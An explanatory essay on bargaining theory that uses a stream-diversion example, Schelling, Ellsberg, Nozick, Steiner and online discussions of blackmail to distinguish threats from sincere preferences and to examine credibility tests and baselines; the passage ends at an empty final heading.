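# Threats and sincere preferences in bargaining

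## What do the two kinds of demand look like in a bargain?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how people who could all gain from an agreement settle its terms. A bargainer can press for better terms by saying what he will do if the other side refuses. This is a threat if he would do the harmful thing only to get his way, and would have no reason to do it if nothing could move the other side. If he would do it anyway, he is expressing a sincere preference. The wording and the harm can be the same in both cases.

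Two landowners share a stream. The upstream owner (the demander) can divert the water before it reaches the downstream owner (the target), and he asks for 12 to leave it alone. If the target pays, the water keeps flowing to him. If the demander diverts it, the target loses 20. A demander who is a farmer wants the water for his own fields and would gain 4 by diverting it. A demander who is an extortioner has no use for the water and would lose 5 by diverting it.

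| What happens | Farmer upstream | Extortioner upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Stream left alone, no payment | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Target pays 12, stream left alone | (12, −12) | (12, −12) |
| Demander diverts the stream | (4, −20) | (−5, −20) |

Each pair gives the demander's payoff first and the target's second, where a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the standard caution that such numbers rank outcomes for one player at a time, and that comparing one player's number with another's is meaningless. The stream payoffs can be added up, though, because they stand for money. Payment adds up to zero, since one party gains the 12 that the other loses. Diversion adds up to −16 with the farmer and −25 with the extortioner, so it is a negative-sum outcome, meaning that the losses outweigh the gains.

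### The same choice for the target

The table's two columns differ in only one number, the demander's number in one of the pairs. In both columns, the target hears the same demand for 12 and faces the same loss of 20. If he believes that diversion will follow a refusal, he pays, because −12 is better than −20, whichever kind of demander lives upstream.

An extortioner's threat can work even though carrying it out would hurt him too. In *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, a lecture for students of international relations, Slantchev (2005) disputes the common belief that a threat works only if it would hurt the other side more than the threatener. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Suppose that American losses in a war would have been twice as large as Soviet losses. Soviet leaders deciding whether to back down would still have compared their own losses from war with their own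 losses from backing down, and American losses would not have affected that comparison. What the threatener stands to lose does affect whether he would really carry out the threat.

Both parties also do better with payment than with diversion in both columns. The farmer prefers 12 to 4, the extortioner prefers 12 to −5, and the target prefers −12 to −20. Moving from diversion to payment is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Economists would therefore count diversion as a waste whichever man lives upstream. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call such outcomes "bargaining failures" and give strikes, lawsuits and wars as examples.

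The extortioner differs from an ordinary seller in what he is selling. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, begins with a house sale. Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, Mohan will pay up to £70,000, and any price in between leaves both of them better off. The £20,000 gap is the surplus, the gain from agreement that they have to divide. If they are equally impatient to agree, Muthoo expects them to split it evenly and settle at £60,000.

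The farmer is in the same position as Aruna. His water is worth 4 to him and 20 to his neighbour, so the surplus is 16 and an even split puts the price at exactly 12, which means his demand isn't even greedy. The extortioner has nothing comparable to offer, because taking the water leaves him worse off. For him and his neighbour, moving from diversion to the top row of the table, where the stream runs on and nobody pays, is also a Pareto improvement, because he goes from −5 to 0 and his neighbour from −20 to 0. The farmer would lose 4 by the same move, so unlike the extortioner he needs some payment before he will give up the water willingly.

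### After a refusal

The disagreement point of a bargain is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement. If the target refuses the farmer's demand, the farmer can divert the stream and get 4 or leave it alone and get 0, so he diverts it, and the disagreement point is (4, −20). The extortioner's bargain has two possible disagreement points, (−5, −20) if he carries out his threat and (0, 0) if he does not.

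A party's best alternative to an agreement is the most it can get if the talks fail. The farmer's is 4, from diverting the stream, and the extortioner's is 0, from leaving it alone. Muthoo uses a similar idea, the outside option, which is what a party gets by leaving the negotiation for good. In his example, another buyer has made Aruna a fixed offer for the house. If that offer is £59,000 and Mohan is already willing to pay £60,000, she gains nothing by saying she will sell to the other buyer unless Mohan pays more, because Mohan knows she would rather have his £60,000. If the other offer is above £60,000, Mohan has to match it.

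Aruna's warning at £59,000 is not credible. A threat or promise is credible if the person who made it would want to carry it out when the time came. A threat that fails this test is called empty. Game theorists check credibility by backward induction, which means starting from the last choice in the game and working backwards. In the stream example, the demander makes the last choice, after the target refuses. The farmer will divert, so a target who looks ahead compares −12 from paying with −20 from refusing, and pays. The extortioner will not divert, because 0 is better than −5. A target who knows this compares −12 with 0 and refuses.

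Threatening a larger harm does not help the extortioner. If diversion cost the target 200 instead of 20, it would still cost the extortioner 5, so he would still prefer to leave the stream alone. Muthoo gives a similar example, in which a corrupt policeman catches a thief with a million dollars and they haggle over a bribe. The policeman gets half the money, because there is a million to divide if they agree. He cannot get more by threatening to report the thief, however heavy the sentence would be, because reporting him would bring the policeman nothing and the thief knows it.

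The extortioner can be dangerous despite these numbers, because he can make a commitment before the target decides. A commitment here is a step that binds an agent to a later action it might otherwise not choose. (Slantchev uses the word more broadly, for any pledge about future action, including threats and promises.) Slantchev describes two ways of making a threat credible that suit the extortioner well. One is to destroy the option of backing down. An army with a river behind it can blow up the only bridge, so that an enemy who wants to avoid a battle has to reckon with troops who cannot retreat. The other is to change the payoffs so that carrying out the threat becomes better than failing to do so. A government that publicly stakes its reputation on getting its way will face political consequences at home if it gives in, which makes its threats easier to believe.

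The extortioner could do the same with a contract. Suppose he agrees to pay a third person 6 if the target refuses to pay and he then leaves the stream alone. After a refusal, he now faces −6 for backing down and −5 for diverting, so he diverts. If the target knows about the contract, the target again compares −12 with −20 and pays. The extortioner collects 12 and never has to hand over the 6. A penalty of 3 would not have worked, since he would rather lose 3 than 5. This fits Muthoo's general principle that such tactics strengthen a bargainer only if he would lose enough by going back on the commitment.

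The contract moved the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−5, −20), which is worse for both men, yet it made the extortioner 12 richer. The farmer needed no contract because growing crops already gave him enough reason to act.

### A target who never pays

The target can also adopt a policy, which is a rule that fixes in advance how an agent will respond to each situation it may meet. Game theorists usually call this a strategy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a complete contingency plan that specifies a choice for every point at which the player may have to move. Suppose the target's policy is never to pay, and everybody along the stream knows this.

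The farmer diverts the stream. He would have preferred the 12, but 4 is better than 0. The target ends up with −20, 8 worse than if he had paid.

If the extortioner signs his contract, the target will refuse to pay, and the extortioner will have to divert the stream and end up with −5. If he doesn't sign, he gets 0. So he doesn't sign or divert the stream, and the target also gets 0, which is 12 better than paying.

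| Target's policy | Target's payoff, farmer upstream | Target's payoff, extortioner upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −12 | −12 |
| Never pay | −20 | 0 |

The two demands looked the same, but their results differ. The farmer's diversion does not depend on being paid, so a known refusal cannot prevent it. The extortioner would divert only to get paid, and a known refusal removes that reason. The argument for refusing threats as a policy starts from this gap between −20 and 0, and the formal tests for telling a threat from a sincere preference are more exact ways to determine what the demander would do if influence were impossible.

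The 0 in the table depends on two assumptions. The first is that the extortioner learns of the policy before he binds himself. If he has already signed, a refusal leads to diversion, and the target gets −20 from him as well. The second is that he responds to what he learns, recognizing that a threat would leave him 5 worse off.

A target choosing how to answer a particular demand also may not know whether the man upstream is sincere. An extortioner has every reason to claim that he wants the water for his crops. A dispute in Victorian Yorkshire shows how hard it can be to tell. According to the London Review of Books's review of *Private Property and Abuse of Rights in Victorian England* (2002), a landowner named Edward Pickles began to dig a shaft that endangered the city of Bradford's water supply. He said he was after flagstone, but he had also offered to sell the city his water rights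 for £11,000, and one of the judges who eventually found in his favour thought his real aim was to make the city buy him out. Bradford would not pay, and Pickles finished digging and cut off the supply. A man would have done this whether he wanted flagstone or had made a threat and could no longer back down.

### Two standard games

Two simpler games often come up in arguments about threats, one about dividing a sum of money and the other about who gives way.

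In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money ($10 in Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*), and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player accepts, each gets the proposed share. Otherwise, both get nothing.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either swerve or drive on. Each driver would most like the other to swerve while he drives on, then for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and last for neither to swerve, in which case they crash.

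## How does a threat differ formally from a sincere preference?

The usual starting point is a definition by the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a declaration that one will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred". The contingency is something the other party controls, such as whether to pay. The extortioner fits the definition because, after a refusal, he would rather hold back and get 0 than act and get −5. The farmer doesn't fit it, since he would rather act and get 4 than hold back and get 0.

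Schelling knows that people use the word "threat" more loosely than this. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police has every reason to do so, while one who says he will shoot usually doesn't. Schelling proposes to call the first statement a warning and reserve "threat" for the second. A warning gives true information about the speaker's incentives, so it can help both sides. If the farmer diverted the stream without saying anything, he would get 4 and his neighbour −20. Because he speaks up first, they can settle on the payment, which leaves them with 12 and −12.

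The definition has no moral content. Schelling applies it to extortion, price wars, most ways a society threatens to prosecute crimes, and two people at breakfast who both want the last slice of toast.

A threat depends on the order of moves. Schelling describes an ordinary commitment as fixing what a person will do, and a threat as fixing how he will react to what someone else does. The other party therefore has to move first, or at least promise in advance how he will move. If the extortioner had to open or close his sluice before hearing his neighbour's answer, he could no longer use it as a threat.

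### The victim's choices and the threatener's

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, puts the same idea into a payoff matrix, which is a table with one party's choices down the side and the other party's choices along the top. The victim can comply or resist. The threatener can then accept the victim's choice or punish him. With the numbers from the stream, and the demander's payoff first as before, the matrix has these entries:

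| | Demander accepts (leaves the stream alone) | Demander punishes (diverts it) |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer upstream, target complies | (12, −12) | (16, −32) |
| Farmer upstream, target resists | (0, 0) | (4, −20) |
| Extortioner upstream, target complies | (12, −12) | (7, −32) |
| Extortioner upstream, target resists | (0, 0) | (−5, −20) |

The matrix contains an outcome not mentioned earlier, in which the target pays and the demander diverts the stream anyway. The target then loses both his 12 and his water.

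Game theorists call a choice dominant if it is the best one whatever the other party does. Diverting the stream is dominant for the farmer, who gets 16 rather than 12 or 4 rather than 0, depending on what his neighbour does. The extortioner's dominant choice is to leave the stream alone, since he then gets 12 rather than 7 or 0 rather than −5.

This is why Ellsberg thinks that threats have a built-in implausibility. Carrying one out leaves the threatener worse off and may even be irrational, so he has to persuade his victim that he would do it anyway. Ellsberg lists four ways to do this: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what a rational person in his place would do, or appear to be irrational. Some threateners, such as Ellsberg's example of Hitler, don't have to pretend to be irrational. The extortioner's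 contract, under which he owes a third person 6 if he backs down, is an example of a forfeit.

To make a threat, in Schelling's general description, a player visibly and irreversibly reduces some of his own payoffs in the matrix. Schelling credits Ellsberg with reaching the same formulation independently. The extortioner's contract fits this description because it reduces his payoff in the one case where the target resists and he backs down. The reduction must be more than 5 to make him carry out the harm, while the farmer needs no reduction. The smallest penalty that would make a demander carry out the harm is therefore a rough measure of how far his demand is from being sincere.

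Once the extortioner has signed, however, he really would rather divert the stream than pay the 6, so he is telling the truth when he says this to his neighbour. Schelling writes that when the commitment comes before the announcement, it changes the real incentives, and the announcement is in effect a warning. Whether the demand began as a threat therefore depends on the extortioner's payoffs before he signed.

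### Promises and assurances

A target who believes that the farmer will divert the stream after a refusal still has a reason not to pay, because the farmer could take the 12 and then gain another 4 by diverting the water anyway. If the target expects this, he refuses, since he would lose 32 by paying and only 20 by refusing. The farmer's warning therefore gets him nothing unless he can also make a believable promise to leave the stream alone once he is paid.

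In the lecture notes *credible commitments*, a promise is a pledge to benefit the other side if it does what the promiser wants. A threat is costly to the person who makes it if it fails, while a promise is costly if it succeeds. The extortioner's threat costs him 5 if his neighbour refuses and he carries it out. The farmer's promise costs him 4 if his neighbour pays, because he gives up the crops he could have grown.

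Textbook authors such as Dixit and Skeath add a fourth term, the assurance, which is to a promise what a warning is to a threat. Someone who gives an assurance says he will do something the other party wants and that he would want to do anyway. The extortioner gives one when he says he will leave the stream alone once he has been paid, since diverting it would leave him with 7 instead of 12. So the farmer combines a warning with a promise, while the extortioner combines a threat with an assurance.

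Each needs outside help to make a different half of his demand credible. The extortioner needs a penalty of more than 5 for backing down after a refusal, and the farmer needs a penalty of more than 4 for diverting the stream after a payment. An ordinary contract can supply the farmer's penalty. Schelling remarks that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because it lets a company make a binding promise. Without it, nobody would lend the company money.

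The same distinction applies to armed robbery. If a shot would bring the neighbours running, the robber would much rather not fire. He is making a threat, and the victim can easily believe that he will leave quietly once he has the money. If the robber would prefer to kill the victim, who is the only witness, he is giving a warning. The warning is credible, but the victim has little reason to hand anything over, because the robber will still want to kill him afterwards. To give the victim a reason, the robber would have to find some way of promising not to shoot.

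### Why the size of the loss does not settle it

Straffin's textbook *Game Theory and Strategy* gives a definition close to Schelling's, in which the threatened response harms both the person threatened and the person making the threat. Destroying value is not enough to distinguish a threat from a sincere preference, because diversion is negative-sum in both versions of the stream example (−16 with the farmer, −25 with the extortioner).

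A cutoff between 16 and 25 would not reliably separate threats from sincere preferences. Suppose that the extortioner's neighbour has less land to water and would lose only 8, and that the extortioner asks him for 6. The payoffs from diversion now total −13, which is less waste than the farmer causes, but the extortioner is still threatening to do something he would rather not do. The total includes the target's payoff, while the distinction depends only on whether the demander gets more or less from diverting the stream than from leaving it alone.

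Comparing the two parties' losses also fails to distinguish a threat from a sincere preference. *Games and Decisions*, by Luce and Raiffa, describes a threat as "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". Schelling rejects this for much the same reason that Slantchev gives in his discussion of the Cuban missile crisis. In one of Schelling's examples, a man at breakfast threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you let him have the last slice of toast. If you know that he has arranged things so that he would have to do it, you give him the toast, just as you would if he had threatened to throw his scrambled eggs at you.

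Schelling also quotes an old history of India on the Bhats and Charans, revered bards who carried bullion through country where even a strong escort could not have protected it. A bard who met robbers announced that he would cut his own limbs and, if that did not stop them, stab himself in the heart. Most robbers feared being responsible for his death and let him go. This was a threat by Schelling's definition even though nearly all of the harm would have fallen on the bard, because a bard who had lost his treasure would presumably still prefer to live.

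### Four tests

Schelling's definition compares what the demander gets by carrying out the harm after a refusal with what he gets by not carrying it out. Four other ways of distinguishing threats from sincere preferences use different comparisons, but all of them separate the farmer from the extortioner in the simple version of the stream example.

The incentive test, which restates Schelling's definition as a question, is whether the demander prefers to carry out the harm after a refusal. The farmer prefers to carry it out, while the extortioner does not.

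The influence test is whether the demander would still carry out the harm if he were sure that the target would never give in. The farmer would, because his crops will grow whether or not his neighbour would ever pay him. The extortioner would not, because he would spend 5 and get nothing from the target.

In the indifference test, we suppose that the target does not mind the harm. For example, he has dug a well, so he loses nothing instead of 20 when the stream is diverted. The farmer still diverts the water because he gains 4 by doing so, but the extortioner leaves the stream alone because threatening to divert it no longer puts any pressure on the target.

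The last test, which can be called the refuser's test, is whether the target is better off if everyone knows that he refuses. It depends on the target's payoffs instead of the demander's. The target is better off with the extortioner but not with the farmer upstream. A yes indicates a threat, whereas in the incentive, influence and indifference tests a yes indicates a sincere preference.

Schelling comes close to the refuser's test when he discusses how people can defend themselves against threats. Someone who visibly makes himself immune to a threat may deter the threatener from making it. Being out of reach can do the same, since a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. Schelling explains the compulsory secret ballot the same way. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot show that he obeyed, so threatening him is pointless. These defences would not help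 against the farmer. If he could not find his neighbour at home, he would divert the stream anyway, and the neighbour would lose the chance to buy the water.

*Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, includes a small matrix that shows the advantage of refusing blackmail. If there is no blackmail, both parties get 0. If the victim gives in to blackmail, he loses 2 and the blackmailer gains 1. If he refuses, both lose 10. A blackmailer who knows that his victim will refuse therefore prefers to leave him alone. Unlike Ellsberg's matrix, this one has no separate choice about punishing. A blackmailer who is refused carries out the threat automatically, so the matrix leaves out whether he would want to.

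The influence test and the refuser's test usually give the same result because the demander is in the same position in both. The influence test imagines that he is sure the target cannot be influenced, and he is sure of this when everyone knows that the target refuses. If the demander would then leave the stream alone, the refuser gets 0, which is better than −12. If he would divert it anyway, the refuser gets −20, which is worse.

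The refuser's test fails if the price is higher than the harm. Suppose the farmer asked for 25. The target would be better off refusing and losing 20, even though the farmer wants the water for his crops just as sincerely as before. The test is therefore informative only about demands that the target would meet if he believed the harm was coming. Like the other tests here, it also assumes that the proper starting point is a flowing stream and no payment, which the two owners might well dispute.

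### Spite and lessons

Suppose a third kind of owner lives upstream, one who has quarrelled with his neighbour for years. Like the extortioner, he has no use for the water and would lose 5 by diverting it, but seeing his neighbour's fields dry would be worth 8 to him, so he would gain 3 overall.

After a refusal he prefers to divert the stream, and he would do it even if he were certain that his neighbour would never pay. If the neighbour had a well, though, he would have no dry fields to enjoy, and he would lose 5 by diverting the stream. He passes the incentive and influence tests but fails the indifference test.

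By Schelling's definition his demand is a warning, because he has said truthfully what he wants to do. A policy of refusing would not protect the target, who would be left with −20, as with the farmer. But this man seems to resemble the extortioner in that the target's loss is his whole reason for diverting the stream. People who argue about threats online have proposed using this motive to distinguish threats from sincere preferences. In one of their examples, somebody builds a highway through an inhabited planet. He is setting out to harm the inhabitants if he builds it there only because they mind, but not if he builds it there because that is the shortest route, however much they mind.

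That is a real difference, but it is a difference between malice and ordinary self-interest, and a target deciding whether to pay has more use for the influence test. He can expect a spiteful man to go through with it. (An extortioner has an obvious motive to pretend to such spite, or even to acquire it.)

Reputation causes the opposite problem by letting a threat pass the incentive test. Suppose the extortioner will make the same demand again next year. If he backs down after a refusal this year, his neighbour will never pay him. If he diverts the stream, he loses 5 now, but his neighbour pays 12 next year, which leaves the extortioner 7 ahead. He therefore prefers to carry out the harm and passes the test, although he has no more use for the water than before.

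A threat to do one enormous thing may be hard to believe, so Schelling describes how a threatener can break it up into a series of small ones and carry out the first few as a "lesson". A government that threatens to end all its foreign aid over a misuse of funds may not sound serious, since this would hurt both countries. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is much easier to believe. The Indian bards had a similar reason for keeping their word, since the standing of their caste depended on it, according to the history that Schelling quotes.

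The extortioner is again making a threat under the influence test. If his neighbour could never be taught, diverting the stream would cost him 5 and there would be no 12 next year. The refuser's test gives the same result. Over the two years, a target who always pays loses 24. A target who refuses once and then gives in loses 20 and then 12, or 32 in total. A target who will never pay, and who the extortioner knows will never pay, loses nothing.

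| Upstream owner | Prefers to divert after a refusal? | Diverts if nobody can be moved? | Diverts if the target does not mind? | Is a known refuser better off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extortioner, single demand | No | No | No | Yes |
| Spiteful neighbour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Extortioner teaching a lesson | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The heading of the third column uses "nobody" because a threat can be meant to influence people other than its target. Suppose the extortioner hopes to collect next year's 12 from somebody else along the stream, who is watching. He would then divert the water even if he were sure that this target could never be influenced, and would stop only if he were sure that nobody could be. The influence test therefore has to cover everyone the demander hopes to influence. Otherwise, a gangster who burns down one shop to frighten the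 other shopkeepers on the street would count as sincere.

This also complicates the refuser's test. The extortioner may make an example of a lone refuser, who would then lose his 20. If everyone along the stream were known to refuse, punishing one of them would not persuade the others to pay, so the extortioner would leave them all alone.

### Keltham and Nethys

Many people met the distinction in *Planecrash*, a very long story that Yudkowsky wrote online with a co-author. Its hero, Keltham, arrives from another world in Creation, a universe ruled by the goddess Pharasma, where a great many souls suffer in Hell after they die. As readers summarize it, Keltham demands that the gods reduce the suffering in Creation, or else he will destroy it. He sincerely prefers destroying Creation to letting it go on as it is, so if the gods refuse, he has every reason to destroy it. The god Nethys prefers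 Creation as it is to no Creation. If he made the same demand, it would be a threat, because he could only be hoping that the other gods would give in.

In *the meeting of their minds*, one part of the story, Keltham and a wizard named Carissa Sevar use a spell to read each other's thoughts, so the reader sees his preference directly. He does not want to kill everyone and is horrified by the prospect, but he intends to do it if there is no other way to end Creation in its present form. He also expects Pharasma to care whether he is threatening her or acting on his best alternative to an agreement. Carissa desperately wants to stop him, but she takes it for granted that he would act the same way if he knew Pharasma would ignore him.

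Her assumption is the influence test, and Keltham passes it. He also passes the incentive test, even though he enjoys nothing about the outcome, because a sincere preference can be for the less terrible of two terrible things. He would presumably go ahead even if the gods did not mind losing Creation, since he is doing it for the souls in Hell. Gods who were known to refuse him would lose Creation. He belongs with the farmer on all four tests, while Nethys would belong with the extortioner.

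Carissa also worries about a case that the tests settle less neatly. Keltham first landed in Cheliax, a country where people treated him badly, and this left him readier to destroy everything. She used to think that Nethys's faction had chosen the spot. She now rejects the idea because it would make Keltham their "threat-by-proxy". The faction would be using a man who sincerely wants to destroy Creation to pressure the other gods, without wanting it destroyed themselves. She thinks somebody else must have chosen the spot, and she wants to know who, in case they were making a threat.

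The method is realistic. Schelling describes people who employ thugs and sadists to collect extortion money, because the victim can believe that a sadist will do what his employer might be unwilling to do. In the stream example, the extortioner could rent his land to a farmer who would gain 4 by diverting the water, and have the tenant pass the neighbour's payment of 12 on to him. The tenant passes all four tests, so we have to ask whether the landlord would have chosen this tenant if he had been sure that the neighbour would never pay. If the farmer simply offered the best rent, the landlord probably would have, and there is no threat. If the landlord turned down a higher rent from someone who had no use for the water, he chose the farmer to get the 12.

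The story does not formally define a threat. Its word "threat" loosely translates a term from Keltham's home world, where the concept is supposed to be mathematically exact. The closest thing to a definition comes from readers' comments, not a published theorem. One commenter separates actions that make sense whether or not the target changes his behaviour from actions that make sense only if he does. Sending killers abroad protects the people at home even if the killers never reform. Crucifying people who do not pay their taxes gains a government nothing unless others start paying. This distinction restates the influence test in more general terms. Another reader found no full explanation in the story and suggested that its parable of the little bird came closest.

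Other commenters doubt that the idea can be made exact at all, particularly with more than two parties. They also point out that it conflicts with the textbook definition. A player in the ultimatum game who says he will reject a low offer is making a threat in Straffin's sense, because rejecting it would cost both players money, but Yudkowsky's characters do not consider this a threat.

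## Against which baseline is a demand a threat?

Whether a demand leaves the target worse off depends on the baseline. Suppose the farmer asks for his 12. The target ends up with −12 if he pays and −20 if he refuses, and both are worse than the 0 he would have with a flowing stream and no payment. But if the farmer would otherwise have diverted the water without asking, the baseline is a dry stream, and the target gains from the demand because he can now lose 12 instead of 20.

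Philosophers use "baseline" for the outcome with which a proposal's result is compared. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if he does not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make him better off. The farmer's words are therefore a threat on one baseline and an offer on the other. Schelling's definition avoids this problem because it depends only on the demander's payoffs after a refusal. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains that theories based on what happens to the person under pressure typically need a baseline.

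### Four conditions for extortion

In *Duller blackmail definitions*, Armstrong (2013) was looking for a decision theory (a general account of how an agent should choose) that would resist blackmail but still be able to negotiate. To do this, he hoped to distinguish threats from offers without relying on a baseline, but he admitted that he was having great trouble.

A decision tree shows where the trouble comes from. The demander moves first, and either does nothing, which leads to the default, or makes a threat. The target then surrenders or resists. If he resists, the demander either carries out the threat or backs down. This is extortion if four conditions hold:

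- The demander likes surrender best of all the outcomes, since otherwise he has no reason to threaten.
- The target likes surrender less than the default.
- The demander likes carrying out the threat less than backing down, and less than the default.
- The target likes the carried-out threat less than the default.

The two middle conditions are meant to make the demand a true threat, and the last to make it extortion. In the stream example, backing down means leaving the water alone without getting anything in return.

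| Condition | Extortioner, default is a flowing stream | Farmer, default is a flowing stream | Farmer, default is a dry stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demander likes surrender best | Yes (12) | Yes (12) | Yes (12) |
| Target likes surrender less than the default | Yes (−12 against 0) | Yes (−12 against 0) | No (−12 against −20) |
| Demander likes carrying it out less than backing down or the default | Yes (−5 against 0) | No (4 against 0) | No (4 against 0 and 4) |
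| Target likes the carried-out threat less than the default | Yes (−20 against 0) | Yes (−20 against 0) | No (−20 against −20) |

The farmer is not an extortioner in either of his columns. If the default is a flowing stream, however, both of the target's conditions hold, and he avoids being an extortioner only because of his crops. None of the conditions concerns fairness, so it is possible to extort fair treatment from somebody. Many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of default.

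On this view, ordinary negotiation is also full of threats, because each side implies that it will walk away if the other refuses its offer. A failed sale is supposed to differ from extortion because it leaves the buyer no worse off than before.

In the house sale, whether Aruna's demand is a threat depends on the default. Suppose she would accept £60,000 if she had to, but tells Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000, that she will walk away unless he pays £65,000. If the default is no sale, Mohan gains £5,000 by giving in, so she has not even made a true threat. If the default is a sale at £60,000, she meets all four conditions for extortion.

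Under these conditions, every effective threat is extortion. A target gives in only if he prefers surrender to the harm, so if he prefers the default to surrender, he must also prefer the default to the harm. Anyone who calls haggling a threat must be using the word more loosely, to mean that Aruna says she will give up a sale she would rather make.

### What people expect and what morality requires

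The best-known philosophical treatment of baselines is Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". As Kiener explains, Nozick uses two of them, the normally expected course of events and the morally required one. The two usually coincide. People normally do not shoot strangers for keeping their wallets, and morality requires them not to, so a robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint is making a threat on both baselines.

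In Nozick's most famous example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does, says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick uses whichever of these two baselines the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him.

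In the stream example, suppose the extortioner has closed his sluice every summer for years out of habit, at a cost of 5 to himself, and now proposes to open it for a payment of 12. The proposal looks like an offer because his neighbour expects a dry stream, but it is a threat if the neighbour has a moral right to the water.

Nozick sometimes judges a proposal against what its recipient expected rather than what morality requires. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses his case of a drug supplier who normally charges an addict $20 a dose and one day demands a disagreeable task as well. If morality requires him to supply nothing, the new terms are an offer by the moral baseline. Nozick thinks they are a threat because the addict expected to get the drug for $20. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that expectations are an unstable standard. In his example, given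 in the course handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer.

In a harder test of Nozick's two baselines, a child is drowning in a pond, and a passer-by tells the father, who cannot swim, that he will pull the child out for $1,000. *Coercion* (2026), an earlier handout from the same course, discusses Nozick's own version, in which a man is drowning. On the baseline of what normally happens, the passer-by is making a threat where people routinely rescue one another and an offer where they routinely let one another drown. On the moral baseline, he is making a threat in either place, since he ought to save the child for nothing. Nozick's rule gives the same answer because the father would prefer a free rescue.

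Under the influence test, the passer-by is making a threat if he would jump in for free once he was sure that the father would never pay. If he would walk on instead, he is selling a rescue, however disgraceful that may be, and a father who is known never to pay will lose his child. The moral baseline is a good guide to whom we should blame but a poor one to when we should refuse. In the farmer's case, too, if the water rightfully belongs to his neighbour, the farmer's demand is a threat on the moral baseline, but refusing it still leaves the neighbour 8 worse off than paying.

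A third baseline, proposed by the philosopher Hillel Steiner in 1975, fits the stream better. It is what would have happened if the demander had made no proposal. *Coercive Offers* sets out Steiner's criteria, which compare both of the target's options with this baseline. The proposal is an offer if complying is better than the baseline and refusing is just as good as it. It is a threat if both are worse. If complying is better and refusing is worse, it is a mixture that Steiner calls a "throffer".

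If neither had made a proposal, the farmer would have diverted the stream and the extortioner would have left it alone. The farmer's neighbour therefore compares the two possible outcomes, −12 and −20, with a baseline of −20, and has received an offer. The extortioner's neighbour compares the same outcomes with a baseline of 0, and has received a threat. An upstream owner who said "let my sheep graze on your bank and I'll pay you 3, or else I'll divert the stream" would be making a throffer.

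*Coercive Offers* objects that an offer can be worse than nothing for the person who receives it. If the farmer asked for 25 to spare his neighbour a loss of 20, that would plainly be an offer, though a bad one, but Steiner's criteria would not count it as an offer.

### Why a lost default might still matter

All of these baselines describe something that can no longer happen, because the demander has already made his demand by the time the target has to decide. The target seems to have no more reason to compare paying with a world without the demand than with a world in which a miracle hands him $1,000. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on Armstrong's post, had earlier tried to explain blackmail without any baseline for this reason.

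Someone who wants to refuse threats without turning down every trade needs a way to tell them apart. If he considers only his own remaining payoffs, he cannot distinguish the farmer from an extortioner who has already committed to carrying out his threat. He also needs a default outcome for comparison, because without one, anybody who refrains from blowing up his car has done him a favor. Nesov suggested that "blackmail" is just the name for a feeling that we should not cooperate, which comes from reasoning we cannot observe. If so, people advised to refuse blackmail must still rely mostly on intuition to recognize it.

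One reply was that the default is whatever takes the demander the least effort, so the default is to leave a car alone, because blowing it up takes work. But a man who enjoys blowing up cars would gladly do the work, and most people would still say he was blackmailing the owner. Another reply was to ask what the demander would do if he did not think the target could respond to incentives, which is close to the influence test. A critic answered that it is unclear what such a target would be like, since everyone responds to something.

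A more convincing reply is that the target could have affected whether the demand was made. If the extortioner had known that his neighbour would refuse, he would have had no reason to threaten him, whereas nothing about the neighbour could have produced the miracle. A related reply concerns what the target wants others to do in future. Someone who pays blackmailers gives them a reason to dig up more of his secrets, while someone who buys goods gives merchants a reason to stock what he likes. On both replies, the default matters when choosing a policy, even though it is no longer available in this case.

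In the comments on Armstrong's post, Richard Kennaway argued that the baseline is an objective fact, namely how things stood before the negotiation. A blackmailer takes away the option of keeping things as they were, while a shopkeeper leaves that option in place and adds another. Armstrong replied that people rarely agree on the baseline, especially when they have a long history of dealing with each other. He compared "pay your taxes, and the police will protect you from criminals" with "pay your taxes, and the police won't smash up your shop". He thought that paying or not paying could have the same consequences in both cases, and that only the assumed starting point would differ.

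Nesov raised a different objection to Kennaway, that the useful baseline is where things were heading when the negotiation began. If a landslide is heading for your house when somebody opens a negotiation, things are about to get worse whether you negotiate or not. The farmer's case is similar. The stream was flowing on the morning he spoke to his neighbour, so by Kennaway's standard he took something away, but the stream was going to run dry anyway.

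Another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, tried to treat blackmail and trade as the same problem of dividing a gain. If the extortioner does not divert the stream, he saves 5 and his neighbour saves 20, so together they have 25 to divide. One obvious division lets each keep what he saves, so nobody pays. Cunningham thinks blackmail feels different from trade because the blackmailer demands more than this natural share, which he calls a Schelling point (an outcome that people expect one another to settle on without discussing it). With the farmer, an even split of the gain again gives the price of 12. Cunningham's approach works well in both cases, but it replaces the question of which baseline to use with the question of which division is natural.

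### Photographs and pay

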